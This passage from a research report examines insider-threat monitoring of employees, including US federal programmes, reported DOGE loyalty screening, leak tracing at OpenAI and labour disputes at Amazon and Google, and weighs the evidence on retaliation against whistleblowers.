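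People can still start a case without a trigger. Cleared staff must take yearly training on how to recognise and report suspicious colleagues, and personnel and security offices refer cases that reach an agreed threshold. A manager in McKee's or Shuren's position could therefore report a critic to the programme, although other people would then assess the report.

The programme soon reached well beyond the intelligence agencies. The Dissenter's *Elon Musk's DOGE Reportedly Installed AI To Root Out 'Disloyal' Government Employees* recounts a McClatchy Newspapers investigation, which found that the programme covered most federal departments, including the Peace Corps, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Agriculture. McClatchy reported that agencies used behaviour profiles of employees, and that agency heads could use the programme to punish a range of conduct besides leaks.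 Current and former officials warned that it could keep important unclassified information from the public and lead to unfounded investigations of loyal staff.

Those warnings, from people in different positions, were about what the programme might do. Matt Fuller went further in a 2016 series for the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers. He wrote that the programme was trying to deter, detect and punish whistleblowing "even within designated channels". The programme's written rules contradict this accusation about its purpose. The more modest claim, that constant surveillance discourages people from speaking to colleagues or congressional committees, does not depend on anyone's motives.

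James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the government needed a way to monitor cleared employees' electronic behaviour "on the job as well as off the job". The Defense Department developed a system that checked the records of at least 100,000 military, civilian and contractor staff. The system looked people up in databases at particular moments, so The Dissenter, which campaigns for whistleblowers, overstates what it reports when it calls this total surveillance. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that errors in such databases could still bring scrutiny on innocent people.

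### What the guides tell agencies about whistleblowers

The order bars the programmes from trying to deter or detect protected disclosures, and one of the 26 minimum standards requires them to follow whistleblower protections. Agencies must work out how to apply these general duties, and they would look to the National Insider Threat Task Force's guides for help.

Most of the specific advice appears under "best practices", which are optional for agencies. According to both the 2017 and 2024 editions, many agencies tell staff that they must not use the programme for political purposes or to retaliate against whistleblowers. Several require analysts to consult whistleblower specialists during an inquiry. Some have benefited from talking to inspectors general, who have experience in both investigating leaks and protecting sources.

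In the seven years between the editions, the advice on whistleblowers hardly changed. One nearby passage became weaker.

| Subject | 2017 guide | 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Warning staff against retaliation | "Many" agencies do this | Same wording |
| Consulting whistleblower specialists during inquiries | "Several" programmes require it | Same wording |
| Discrimination complaints | On the list of useful personnel records | Still on the list |
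| Programme staff who know how to respond to an alert without breaking the law | "All" | "Most" |
| Agencies assessed | More than 85 | More than 97 |

The change from "all" to "most" may only reflect what assessors found when they visited more agencies. But the sentence comes under the heading "Meeting the Standard", so an agency could read it as permission to leave some staff untrained, even though the standard still calls for full training.

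The entry on discrimination complaints, which the guides call "equal opportunity complaints", matters more to a whistleblower. It appears beside disciplinary records, mental health records and complaints about lateness. An analyst could use such a complaint in an employee's favour, for example to explain why she had stopped talking to her team. The guides do say that personnel records can clear up apparently odd behaviour, but they also describe these records as useful for revealing "unmet employee expectations". On that reading, a complaint about unlawful treatment becomes a sign of disgruntlement.

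Inspectors general hold even more sensitive files, because federal employees take reports of wrongdoing to them. The minimum standards require each programme to have a procedure for requesting information from inspectors general. The 2017 guide describes agencies where a more senior official makes the final decision if an inspector general refuses. Investigators may have good reason to ask, for example when a suspected spy is already under investigation for fraud. The agency must protect whatever it receives, but the passage makes no exception for the identity of someone who has reported misconduct.

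Both guides tell agencies not to collect or keep information that relates *solely* to constitutionally protected activity such as speech or religion. This would protect an employee whose only unusual act was to criticise a policy, but it would be less helpful to Smith, whose emails to Congress appeared in the same set of screenshots as possible evidence of a leak.

### The programmes' defence

The strongest evidence for these programmes comes from spies whom nobody reported. The National Insider Threat Task Force describes espionage cases in which colleagues admitted only after an arrest that they had noticed something suspicious. Some had not thought it important or understood what it meant, while others did not know how to report it or did not want a reputation as a snitch.

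Training can help with most of these problems, and the Task Force cites them mainly to argue for training. Monitoring software adds a warning that doesn't depend on colleagues coming forward. But like the case studies of grievances, the examples don't show how many harmless employees seemed just as suspicious to their colleagues.

Officials can also point to the damage from mass leaks. Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, gave classified files to WikiLeaks, and in 2013 Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. The Dissenter calls both whistleblowers and notes that some of the surveillance Snowden revealed was unlawful. But an agency can't easily let each employee decide which secrets to publish, and someone who copies thousands of files may expose operations unrelated to any wrongdoing. The order's exception for protected disclosures ordinarily wouldn't cover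 giving classified files to an outsider, so insider-threat programmes are meant to catch people who do so, whatever their reasons.

The official position is that whistleblowing through approved channels is not a threat. The Task Force describes promoting it as "a lawful mission". In June 2013 HHS emailed all its staff to explain both its power to monitor them and the laws that protect those who reveal waste, fraud or abuse. Employees who read the email would at least have known that monitoring could overlap with protected disclosures, which the FDA's log-on notice had not mentioned.

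### Reports of loyalty screening in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team set up to cut federal spending, was using AI to look for disloyalty at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to The Dissenter, two people told Reuters that the AI searched for language hostile to President Trump or Musk. They said Trump-appointed officials had told EPA managers that the monitoring covered Microsoft Teams, which staff use for chats and video calls. A third person had also heard that the AI was looking for anti-Trump and anti-Musk language. Agencies denied the report.

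The evidence is thin because all three people were anonymous and were passing on what officials had told managers or staff. The officials might also have exaggerated the surveillance to keep employees quiet. The account is technically plausible, since employers can already buy software that sorts messages in this way. It has no details on what product DOGE might have used, how many messages it searched or whether anyone lost a job as a result.

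If the report is accurate, targets would have been chosen differently than at the FDA, where managers began with a leak and a suspect and recorded far too much while looking for evidence. Software searching for hostility to the president would identify people by their opinions. A scientist who wrote to a colleague that a new pollution policy was reckless, and named the president, could be flagged without having leaked or copied anything.

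Such a search would also conflict with the insider-threat guides, which advise against political use and against keeping information solely about protected speech. But that advice might not have applied, because the guides cover programmes that mainly protect classified information, and a DOGE search of ordinary office chats at the EPA could have fallen outside them.

The same month, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government scientists and other environmental staff, warned EPA employees not to use a new wireless network on their personal phones and laptops. Starlink, a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, apparently ran the network. The group said the EPA would be able to collect data on employees' private internet use and build profiles of people whose interests might displease their superiors. It gave no example of the agency doing so. Still, employees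 who took the warning seriously had a reason to be careful about what they read, even on their own phones.

Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026) reports that in March 2026, in a related case, Judge Christopher Cooper refused to dismiss a claim that DOGE had violated federal employees' privacy by accessing their personal information. The same court had dismissed the FDA scientists' case, but these employees are relying on the Privacy Act, and Cooper found that they had adequately alleged a concrete injury. Their case does not test the claim about loyalty screening. It is now in discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, so the employees may learn which of their records DOGE opened.

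## How have companies used monitoring on organisers, critics and leakers?

Private companies have no inspector general, so outsiders rarely learn how their security teams decide whom to watch. Most of the public evidence comes from labour disputes, leaked documents and, in Amazon's case, a job advertisement. That evidence includes a fair amount about security staff and data-access rules but hardly anything about risk scores.

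### Amazon's advertisement for analysts

On 1 September 2020, Vice reported that Amazon was advertising for two intelligence analysts whose duties would include tracking "labor organizing threats". The jobs were in the Global Intelligence Program, a security team that also deals with insider threats and industrial espionage. One listing mentioned organised labour three times. According to a passage quoted by The Business of Business, the analysts would also track the "funding and activities" of "internal and external" campaigns against the company. Internal campaigns would presumably be run by Amazon's own staff. Bloomberg News' *Amazon posts then deletes job posting to research union threats* (2020) reports that the analysts would compile information the company could use to seek restraining orders against activists.

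Hackett (2020) reported in *After public outcry, Amazon deletes listings for 2 intelligence jobs* that Amazon deleted both listings the same day. A spokesperson told Vice that the post was "not an accurate description of the role" and that Amazon had since corrected it, but did not answer questions about the mistake. One listing had been on Amazon's site since 6 January and the other since 21 July. It would be an unusually detailed mistake, since the text covered campaign funding and which of the company's lawyers the analysts would brief, though careless wording can stay on a recruitment site for months.

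Dania Rajendra, then director of Athena, a coalition of groups that organise Amazon workers, called the listing "proof" that Amazon meant to keep targeting people who speak out. The listing is good evidence that somebody at Amazon classed organisers as a security threat, much as Forcepoint had classed "internal activists", but it is weaker evidence of what the analysts went on to do. The quoted passages don't describe any scoring software, and since Amazon was advertising for analysts, it presumably expected people to do much of the work.

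In April 2020, Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, had built a heat map to track the threat of unionisation. A letter to Amazon from the Office of Senator Schatz (2020) cites news reports that the company was monitoring workers' closed Facebook groups and that a leaked memo described new software for tracking unions.

The heat map is the closest of these to a risk score. Heat maps usually compare places, so this one probably rated shops rather than individual employees. If so, a shop worker could attract attention because of where she worked, even if she had never complained about anything.

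### Google's rules on access to data

In late 2019 Google fired two engineers, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, saying they had violated its data-security policies. According to Fortune (2020), they were among several employees who had criticised Google's contracts with US Customs and Border Protection and its hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects the right to organise, accused Google of illegally spying on several organisers and then firing these two. The accusation came in a complaint, which starts a case before a judge and is not a finding that Google broke the law.

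According to Vice, the complaint concerned two Google rules. One limited certain "need to know" documents to particular staff, and the board alleged that Google had enforced it only against employees engaged in legally protected activity. The other, which Google announced in November 2019, barred employees from opening colleagues' calendars "without a business purpose". The board alleged that Google had introduced this rule to discourage organising. Google fired Berland on 25 November.

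Both rules are reasonable as written. A calendar can reveal a secret product or a planned acquisition, and Google holds so much personal data that it needs to limit what its staff can open. But when many people break a rule, an employer can choose whom to punish. Suppose access logs show that 200 people opened a restricted document without a business reason, and that five of them are organisers. An employer that investigates only those five can cite a real breach in each case. None of the five could tell from her own records that 195 others had broken the same rule and not been investigated.

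The pump engineer would be vulnerable to this because she opened test reports from projects she did not work on. Her employer could dismiss her for that without mentioning the regulator.

An employer that fitted an insider-risk system's weights to those five cases would build the same bias into its scores. This is an inference from how such systems work. The allegations against Google concern its managers' decisions, and nothing in them suggests that Google used a risk score to identify Berland or Spiers.

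Google's case against Spiers, a security engineer, was about tools more than documents. She had created a pop-up message informing colleagues of their labour rights, and KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* reports that Google said it fired her for abusing her access to internal tools. Any security department would worry about an engineer who used its tools for her own purposes, however worthy. It is less clear whether Google would have fired someone who had used the same access to announce a charity run.

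No judge decided that. Fortune (2021) reports that Google denied wrongdoing and reached a private settlement with Berland, which the board approved in July 2021. In September, a trial on the other claims was in its third week. Masmoudi (2022), a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, reports that the judge ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as legally privileged. In March 2022 Google settled with four former engineers on undisclosed terms. Spiers was only partly pleased, and said Google could fire anyone it wanted "if they're willing to put up a fight in court".

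In an earlier dispute, Google fired an employee for violating guidelines that prohibited staff from sharing confidential information. The employee complained to the labour board and sued, arguing that the guidelines were so broad that they stopped people from discussing their working conditions. Google revised the guidelines in 2017, and in December 2023 agreed to pay $27 million to settle the case. Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* reports that, if the court approved the deal, around 100,000 employees would get $20 to $70 each and most of the money would go to the state of California.

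The breadth of such a rule matters more when software enforces it. A manager can decide that a message about pay is harmless even if the rule technically forbids it, but a classifier trained to find breaches would flag the message every time unless someone had configured it to allow such messages.

### Tracing leaks with a language model

AI companies guard their research closely, partly because competitors and foreign governments want it. Their staff may know about dangers that the public does not, such as a model that failed a safety test. A leak may therefore be a theft of trade secrets, a warning or both.

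In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using a "special version" of ChatGPT to find out who had talked to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the report. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, OpenAI's security team gives the text to the model, which has access to internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The model looks for files and channels that contain the published information, then lists who had access to them.

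The report relies on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that searches Slack messages and documents from plain-language requests. That makes the report technically plausible, but The Decoder only speculates that the two tools are related.

Unlike the scoring systems at Forcepoint and Microsoft, a tool like this starts from a known leak and is used only to find who could have been the source of a particular article. Each further article can shorten the list. If 300 people in a company of 2,000 could open the document behind one article and 200 could open the document behind another, about 30 people (300 × 200 ÷ 2,000) would be on both lists by chance, assuming access were spread at random. A third article based on a document open to 200 people would cut that to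 about three.

In practice, though, access isn't random. Executives, lawyers and safety reviewers read across many projects, so they would be on most of the lists whether or not they had ever spoken to a reporter. The method also assumes that one person was the source for all three articles. A source who heard the news in conversation may not be on any of the lists.

A search that matches text puts people who have objected in writing at particular risk. Suppose a newspaper reports the pump fault and the engineer's employer has a similar tool. Her message to her manager would probably be one of the closest matches, because it describes the same fault. She would come to the security team's attention even if a colleague had been the source.

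Better accuracy would prevent the false flags discussed so far, which fall on people who have done nothing the system is meant to catch, but it would not protect whistleblowers. A leak-tracing tool that never made a mistake would identify someone who had gone to a newspaper about a dangerous product as reliably as someone who had sold the design.

### What AI companies promise staff who raise concerns

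Whether an employee needs to go to the press depends partly on how well other ways of raising concerns work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) offers several, including an anonymous reporting line. It also lists many kinds of misconduct, some of which overlap with what whistleblowers do.

| What the employee does | How OpenAI's policy treats it |
|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company | Allowed, and protected from retaliation if done in good faith |
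| Refuses to take part in misconduct | Protected from retaliation |
| Leaks confidential information to the media | Misconduct |
| Creates or uses an unauthorised communication channel | Misconduct |
| Takes documents outside the company's IT system | Misconduct "unless protected by law" |

The pump engineer's letter to the regulator would fall in the first row. If she had first discussed it with a colleague in a private chat group, that conversation might fall in the fourth. OpenAI has an ordinary security reason for the rule, since it can't protect or preserve company information in places it doesn't know about. A system that enforced the rule could still flag two employees deciding whether to make a report.

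OpenAI's policy protects refusal only when an employee refuses to take part in misconduct, which it defines mainly as conduct that violates the law or OpenAI's policies, or that endangers people in the workplace. An objector might refuse to work on a model because she thinks its release would be dangerous, even though it breaks no rule. The policy would protect her for raising this as an "AI Safety Concern", but it does not clearly protect her refusal. After reviewing the concern, OpenAI's compliance team may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. The policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a dispute over a bad performance review would depend on whether the review was honest.

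OpenAI says it can't access the metadata (such as the sender's network address) that would identify someone who uses the anonymous line. That is a real safeguard, but the content of a report can also reveal who wrote it. The leak-tracing tool, as The Information described it, works from content. If OpenAI gave it the text of an anonymous report, the tool could in principle list the people with access to the same facts. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and the company promises to respect requests for anonymity. But the policy allows the security department to lead some investigations of misconduct reports, after a check for conflicts of interest.

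The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, had sent OpenAI criticisms of its earlier three-page policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new 13-page version wholly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI calls it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI company has published. It also notes that only the appendix for the European Union requires OpenAI to get consent before sharing the identity of a person who raised a concern. The policy does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives, or how an employee could appeal.

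Other companies had published less. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not released their policies. Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on developing powerful models safely. According to AIWI, Anthropic says it handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Such policies may be good, but outsiders can't check whether they treat calling a journalist the same way as theft.

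The companies have reasons besides embarrassment to be cautious. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It prohibits revealing them, subject to the right to make protected disclosures, because of the technology's importance to US national security. According to The Information, several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against legislation that includes protections for whistleblowers, on the grounds that it could expose trade secrets.

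OpenAI's history makes some of its critics doubtful. Until 2024 it required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a complaint by whistleblowers to the US financial regulator over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Grassley (2024) was concerned that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures. Such agreements can silence people without any monitoring, but someone who has signed one has more reason to fear a tool that traces leaks.

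### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI also had reason to fear conventional spying. On about 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days. The company fired an engineer, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The claims that follow about the engineer are allegations.

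According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security cameras recorded the employee about six times in September near the room, which the employee had no authority to use. The employee had also used a workplace productivity tool to ask repeatedly about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. After the device was found, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it recorded the employee coming in and checking behind the television. A bag the employee had left elsewhere in the building contained a second recorder.

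OpenAI says it "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this identified an employee. It has not explained which records the models examined, or how much of the work its security staff did. OpenAI used the models after people had found the recorder, and its statement does not mention a risk score or an earlier alert about the employee.

The investigation was much easier because it began after somebody had found a recorder. Unusually frequent questions about meeting rooms are almost worthless as a general indicator of spying, but quite useful as a clue to a known event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a company's 3,000 staff ask such questions. Before anyone finds a recorder, a search for these people produces 150 names, and perhaps none of them is a spy. Once somebody finds one, investigators can start by checking camera footage for people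 who were near the room without an obvious reason. If 20 innocent people fit that description, and they asked about rooms at the same 5% rate, only about one of them would match on both counts.

In October OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer data. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court has since ordered the employee held, after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". On 24 November, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also alleged the employee had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents.

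Those allegations don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because a confidential file need not contain weights, code or customer data. If true, they are also the best argument in this case for monitoring software. Many insider-risk systems look for uploads of company files to outside storage, and an alert might have exposed the employee before anyone looked behind the television. Such an alert would have required records of file movements, but no analysis of anyone's mood or opinions.

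DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. A locked conference room would keep out a spy without anyone having to judge employees' loyalty. Tighter rules on documents and calendars are riskier for critics, since the dispute at Google was about whether the company had enforced such rules only against employees who organised.

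## What does being flagged or speaking up cost people and organisations?

Employers rarely disclose what happens to the people their insider-risk systems flag. Survey researchers and government watchdogs count people who report wrongdoing, so there is much more evidence about them. Most of that evidence doesn't separate workplaces with monitoring software from those without, but it gives a rough idea of how the pump engineer's employer might treat her after learning of her letter to the regulator.

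### How often employers punish people who report

ECI, a US research and membership organisation on business ethics, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries online between August 2022 and January 2023 for *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023). It asked whether they had seen any of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year, whether they had reported it, and whether they had suffered retaliation afterwards.

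The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, also surveys them. Its report *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) uses a 2010 survey of about 42,000 employees, in which the Board asked those who had reported wrongdoing whether management had punished or threatened them for it in the past 12 months. For *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023), the Board asked all respondents whether an official in their work unit had taken or threatened action against an employee for disclosing wrongdoing in the past two years.

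Official case records show much lower numbers. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts complaints from federal employees, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers investigations the office closed between April and September 2025.

| Source | People or cases counted | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
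| ECI | Employees who had reported misconduct | Retaliation, as they perceived it | 46% (median of 42 countries) |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 survey | Federal employees identified as the source of a report | Reprisal or a threat of it, as they perceived it | 36% |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2021 survey | All federal employees who answered | Retaliation for a disclosure, seen or experienced | 6.5% |
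| U.S. Office of Special Counsel | 6,210 closed complaints of all kinds | Favourable outcome for the employee | About 5% (295 cases) |
| DoD Office of Inspector General | Nine full reprisal investigations | Investigators substantiated the complaint | One of the nine |

Much of the variation in reported retaliation rates comes from which people are counted. In the Board's 2010 survey, about 400 respondents said management had punished or threatened them. They made up 36% of the people identified as the source of a report, but only about 1% of all respondents.

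Retaliation also has a narrower meaning in law than in a survey. For federal employees, it requires a personnel action, such as a demotion, a transfer or a poor appraisal. Of those 400 people, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, which can make a job miserable but is not a personnel action. The law also covers only certain kinds of disclosure. An employee who complains about an ordinary bad decision and then misses a promotion may sincerely report retaliation in a survey and still have no legal claim.

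Self-reports can also vary widely between surveys. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reports that 22% of US employees who reported misconduct suffered retaliation in 2013, and 44% did in the latest survey. *Retaliation Against Whistleblowers Is on the Rise* (Kronk, 2021) puts the next US figure at nearly 80%. Actual retaliation probably did not rise almost fourfold in under a decade. ECI had changed its questions by then, and it does not compare its newer global results with those from before 2020.

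Surveys of current employees can miss the worst cases. In the Board's 2010 survey, 9% of the 400 said they had lost their jobs for reporting. The Board found this odd, because those employees could only have received the survey if the government had reinstated or rehired them. Anyone who was fired and stayed out of government was not in the sample.

Official figures leave out retaliation that nobody can prove. An article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, explains that investigators compare the date of a complaint with the date of the punishment and check whether the superior knew or suspected who had complained. A careful manager can leave little evidence on either point. *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger*, given to Congress, says that the Defense Department's inspector general dismissed 86% of military reprisal cases without a full investigation after promising reforms in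 2011. It had substantiated seven of more than 1,300 complaints from civilians and contractors.

The 5% success rate at the Office of Special Counsel covers 6,210 complaints about nepotism, discrimination and other banned practices as well as whistleblower reprisal, although reprisal accounted for 219 of the 295 favourable outcomes. Agencies dismissed large numbers of probationary staff that year, and the office decided that the dismissals were not a banned practice. If many of the new complaints were about these dismissals, they would have lowered the rate.

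The 36% figure is probably the most useful of these for the engineer, because it concerns people whose employers knew who had made the report. But it is old, comes from government and depends on employees' beliefs about their managers' motives. Federal watchdogs seem to take the risk seriously. In 2010 the Board asked inspectors general's offices what they would tell someone they cared about who was considering a report to such an office. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning, especially about retaliation.

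There are fewer figures on objectors and dissenters. In the Board's 2021 survey, 5.8% of respondents had seen or experienced retaliation against someone for refusing to break a law, rule or regulation, close to the 6.5% who had seen or experienced it for a disclosure. ECI's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023) reports that just over half of employees worldwide think people can question management's decisions without retaliation. The rest include people with no opinion either way, so not all of them expect retaliation.

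### What can follow a flag

A flag does little harm if an analyst closes it within a minute and nobody else hears of it. Most of the harm comes when the analyst investigates further.

If the engineer's copying raises an alert and its meaning is unclear, a cautious analyst might record the engineer's screen for a while and search her old messages. Neither step is a punishment, but the recording could capture her lawyer's advice, as the FDA's software captured the scientists' correspondence with their lawyers, and the search could turn up things unrelated to the alert.

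A long enough search will find a broken rule in most people's records. Suppose an employee has a 5% chance each month of breaking some minor rule, such as emailing a file home. An investigator who goes back one year has a 46% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.95¹²), which rises to 71% over two years. The 5% is invented, but at any steady rate of small breaches, the chance of finding one rises the further back the investigator looks. If the search finds a breach, the employer could discipline the engineer for something she really did.

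People who handle classified material can lose their livelihood along with their access. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) found that a Navy official at a cyberwarfare unit had recommended revoking an employee's eligibility for classified information as a reprisal. In another case, an agency's chief financial officer complained to its leaders, its inspector general and Congress. According to the complaint, the agency responded by suspending the officer's security clearance, then placing the officer on administrative leave and finally dismissing them. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel reports that the case ended in a settlement that included $600,000, so nobody ruled on the allegation. Both cases concern decisions by officials, not risk scores, but an alert about a critic would give a clearance office a ready-made reason to act.

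An employer may also tell someone under investigation to keep quiet about it, usually to protect evidence or other people's privacy, but such an order can be unlawful. A Navy captain in Hawaii gave a junior officer a letter that barred communication with "other entities" on certain matters. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the letter unlawfully restricted the officer's communication because it did not make clear that the officer could still contact Congress and inspectors general.

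Other people can suffer too. If a colleague had given the engineer one of the test reports in confidence, a search of her messages would probably reveal the colleague's name.

Monitoring can also reveal who made a report. In 2010, 42.5% of federal employees who reported wrongdoing said they were identified as the source, and 36% of those people perceived reprisal or a threat of it. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of everyone who reported was identified and perceived reprisal or a threat. If monitoring raised the share identified to 60% and the 36% rate stayed the same, that would rise to about 22%. The 60% is hypothetical, and both estimates assume, without evidence, that only identified people suffer reprisal.

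The files an investigation creates can also do damage. Gelman and colleagues describe how managers at the clothing chain H&M in Nuremberg kept records of employees' health and family problems on a network drive, and an error made them visible to others. A file on a suspected leaker would be at least as sensitive and, unlike a disciplinary record, might concern someone who had done nothing wrong.

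The same records could occasionally help the person who was flagged. An employee who alleges retaliation usually has to show that her manager knew about her report. If the system's log showed that security staff told the engineer's manager about her letter the day before he or she wrote a damning review, the engineer would have good evidence of knowledge and timing. But she would first have to learn that the log existed and persuade someone to hand it over.

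### How a bad review can feed the risk score

Some retaliation can make the software more likely to flag the person who suffered it. Suppose the engineer objects to the pump's release in March and copies the test reports the same month. In April her manager, annoyed by her objections, gives her a poor performance review. Her employer uses Microsoft's "risky users" template, so the review triggers risk scoring. The policy also covers her copying in March, which raises an alert. An analyst sees a poor performer who took files from other teams' projects and refers her to HR. Her manager now appears to have independent evidence that he was right about her, although his own review triggered the scoring.

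This is a deduction from the product's design, not an account of a real case. But at least the first step, a poor appraisal after a report, is common. Half of the roughly 400 federal employees who perceived reprisal or threats in 2010 said they had received a poor appraisal because of their report. In a case the U.S. Office of Special Counsel mediated in 2025, an employee who had raised concerns about patient safety alleged that their agency had retaliated with a reassignment and a lower performance rating. The agency agreed to provide a new position, a payment and restored leave.

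Managers also distort appraisals for other reasons. In a 1984 case that the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board cites, a judge found that an official had downgraded an employee's appraisal to hurt his chances of becoming a detective. If a system treats every review as a neutral fact about the employee, the manager's motives will affect its assessment.

The alerts could then make the trigger seem to work. For example, an employer might have 1,000 staff, of whom 100 have poor reviews. If 10% of people with poor reviews and 10% of everyone else copied files in a way the policy would count as risky, but the policy scored only people with poor reviews, it would raise about 10 alerts and miss about 90 other people who did the same thing. Someone who looked only at the alerts might conclude that poor performers are the ones who take files, even though both groups did so at the same rate.

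The mistake could also affect later scores if the employer trained its next model on those alerts or put the flagged people in a priority group.

Timing makes this worse for a whistleblower. ECI reports that in its earlier surveys, retaliation began within three weeks of a report and usually continued for a year or longer. The scoring could therefore begin while the regulator was still deciding whether to investigate, when the engineer would most need her documents.

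Employers do have a reason to use poor reviews as a trigger, because someone who expects to lose their job has a motive to take files with them. Most poor reviews presumably have nothing to do with whistleblowing, so the policy could work fairly well for the workforce as a whole and still be badly wrong about the few people whose reviews were a punishment for whistleblowing.

### Whether monitoring deters misconduct or keeps people quiet

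In their review, Ruohonen and Saddiqa describe deterrence theory, in which people weigh what they could gain from an offence against the likely penalty. Monitoring, such as logging and audits, makes thieves more likely to be caught, so it should deter some potential thieves. But they also found that deterrence tends to work less well on people with technical skills, and many known insider attacks involved system administrators, programmers and other technical staff.

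Social exchange theory, which the same review describes, gives a reason to expect the opposite. It holds that employees treat their employer as it treats them, so people who feel mistreated are more likely to misbehave. Strict controls may reduce trust, and Ruohonen and Saddiqa think a high-trust workplace probably has fewer insider incidents. Both effects could occur in the same office, and the theories don't show which is larger. For example, monitoring might stop one employee from stealing a customer list and make another, who would never have stolen anything, care less about protecting it.

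An employer's explanation may also matter. Gelman and colleagues write that employees often see monitoring as a sign of distrust, but that a clear purpose can soften this view. As an example of how an employer can lose this benefit, they cite Barclays, which introduced software that gave managers anonymous figures on how long staff worked at their desks and later changed it to track individuals. Employees who had accepted the anonymous version would have good reason to doubt the bank's next promise about monitoring.

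Retaliation seems to affect even people who only witness it. In the 2021 survey by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 64% of employees who had seen no banned practice in their workplace counted as engaged in their work, compared with 33% of those who had seen one without being a victim and 16% of victims. These figures cover all banned practices, including discrimination and nepotism, not just retaliation. Some of the difference may also exist because people who already dislike their jobs are readier to see wrongdoing.

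If witnessing retaliation does make people withdraw, their risk scores could rise too, because some systems count withdrawal as a warning sign. By punishing the engineer, the pump maker might make several of her teammates look like insider threats.

Half of employees who see misconduct already do not report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies. A summary by Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, reports that 59% of people who would not report misconduct cite fear of retaliation. In another survey, covered by the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, more than two in five US respondents feared that speaking up would get them fired, and 35% doubted that their employer would do anything about the problem.

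Fear of reporting misconduct may not be limited to junior staff. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. Four in ten board members said they had suffered retaliation for reporting misconduct or seen it happen to someone else, compared with 16% of employees, though board members may simply learn about more cases.

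None of these figures measures how much of the silence comes from monitoring. Monitoring could plausibly contribute, because people who fear retaliation want confidentiality. ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) reports that employees tend to doubt their reports will stay confidential where the culture discourages speaking up. Employees who know that the company can read their messages have another reason to doubt it.

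People deciding whether to report something often give other considerations more weight than fear. When the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees in 2010 what would matter in that decision, 97% said it would be important if lives were at risk. Whether the agency would act on the report mattered more to them than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. People may be less willing to report in practice than they say in a survey, but the answers suggest that monitoring would deter fewer reports about a deadly pump than about padded expenses or a wasteful contract.

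Training may also help. In the same survey, 74% of employees who said their agency had taught them their rights thought whistleblowers had adequate protection, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. Agencies that train their staff well may also treat them better in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap.

### What organisations lose when people keep quiet

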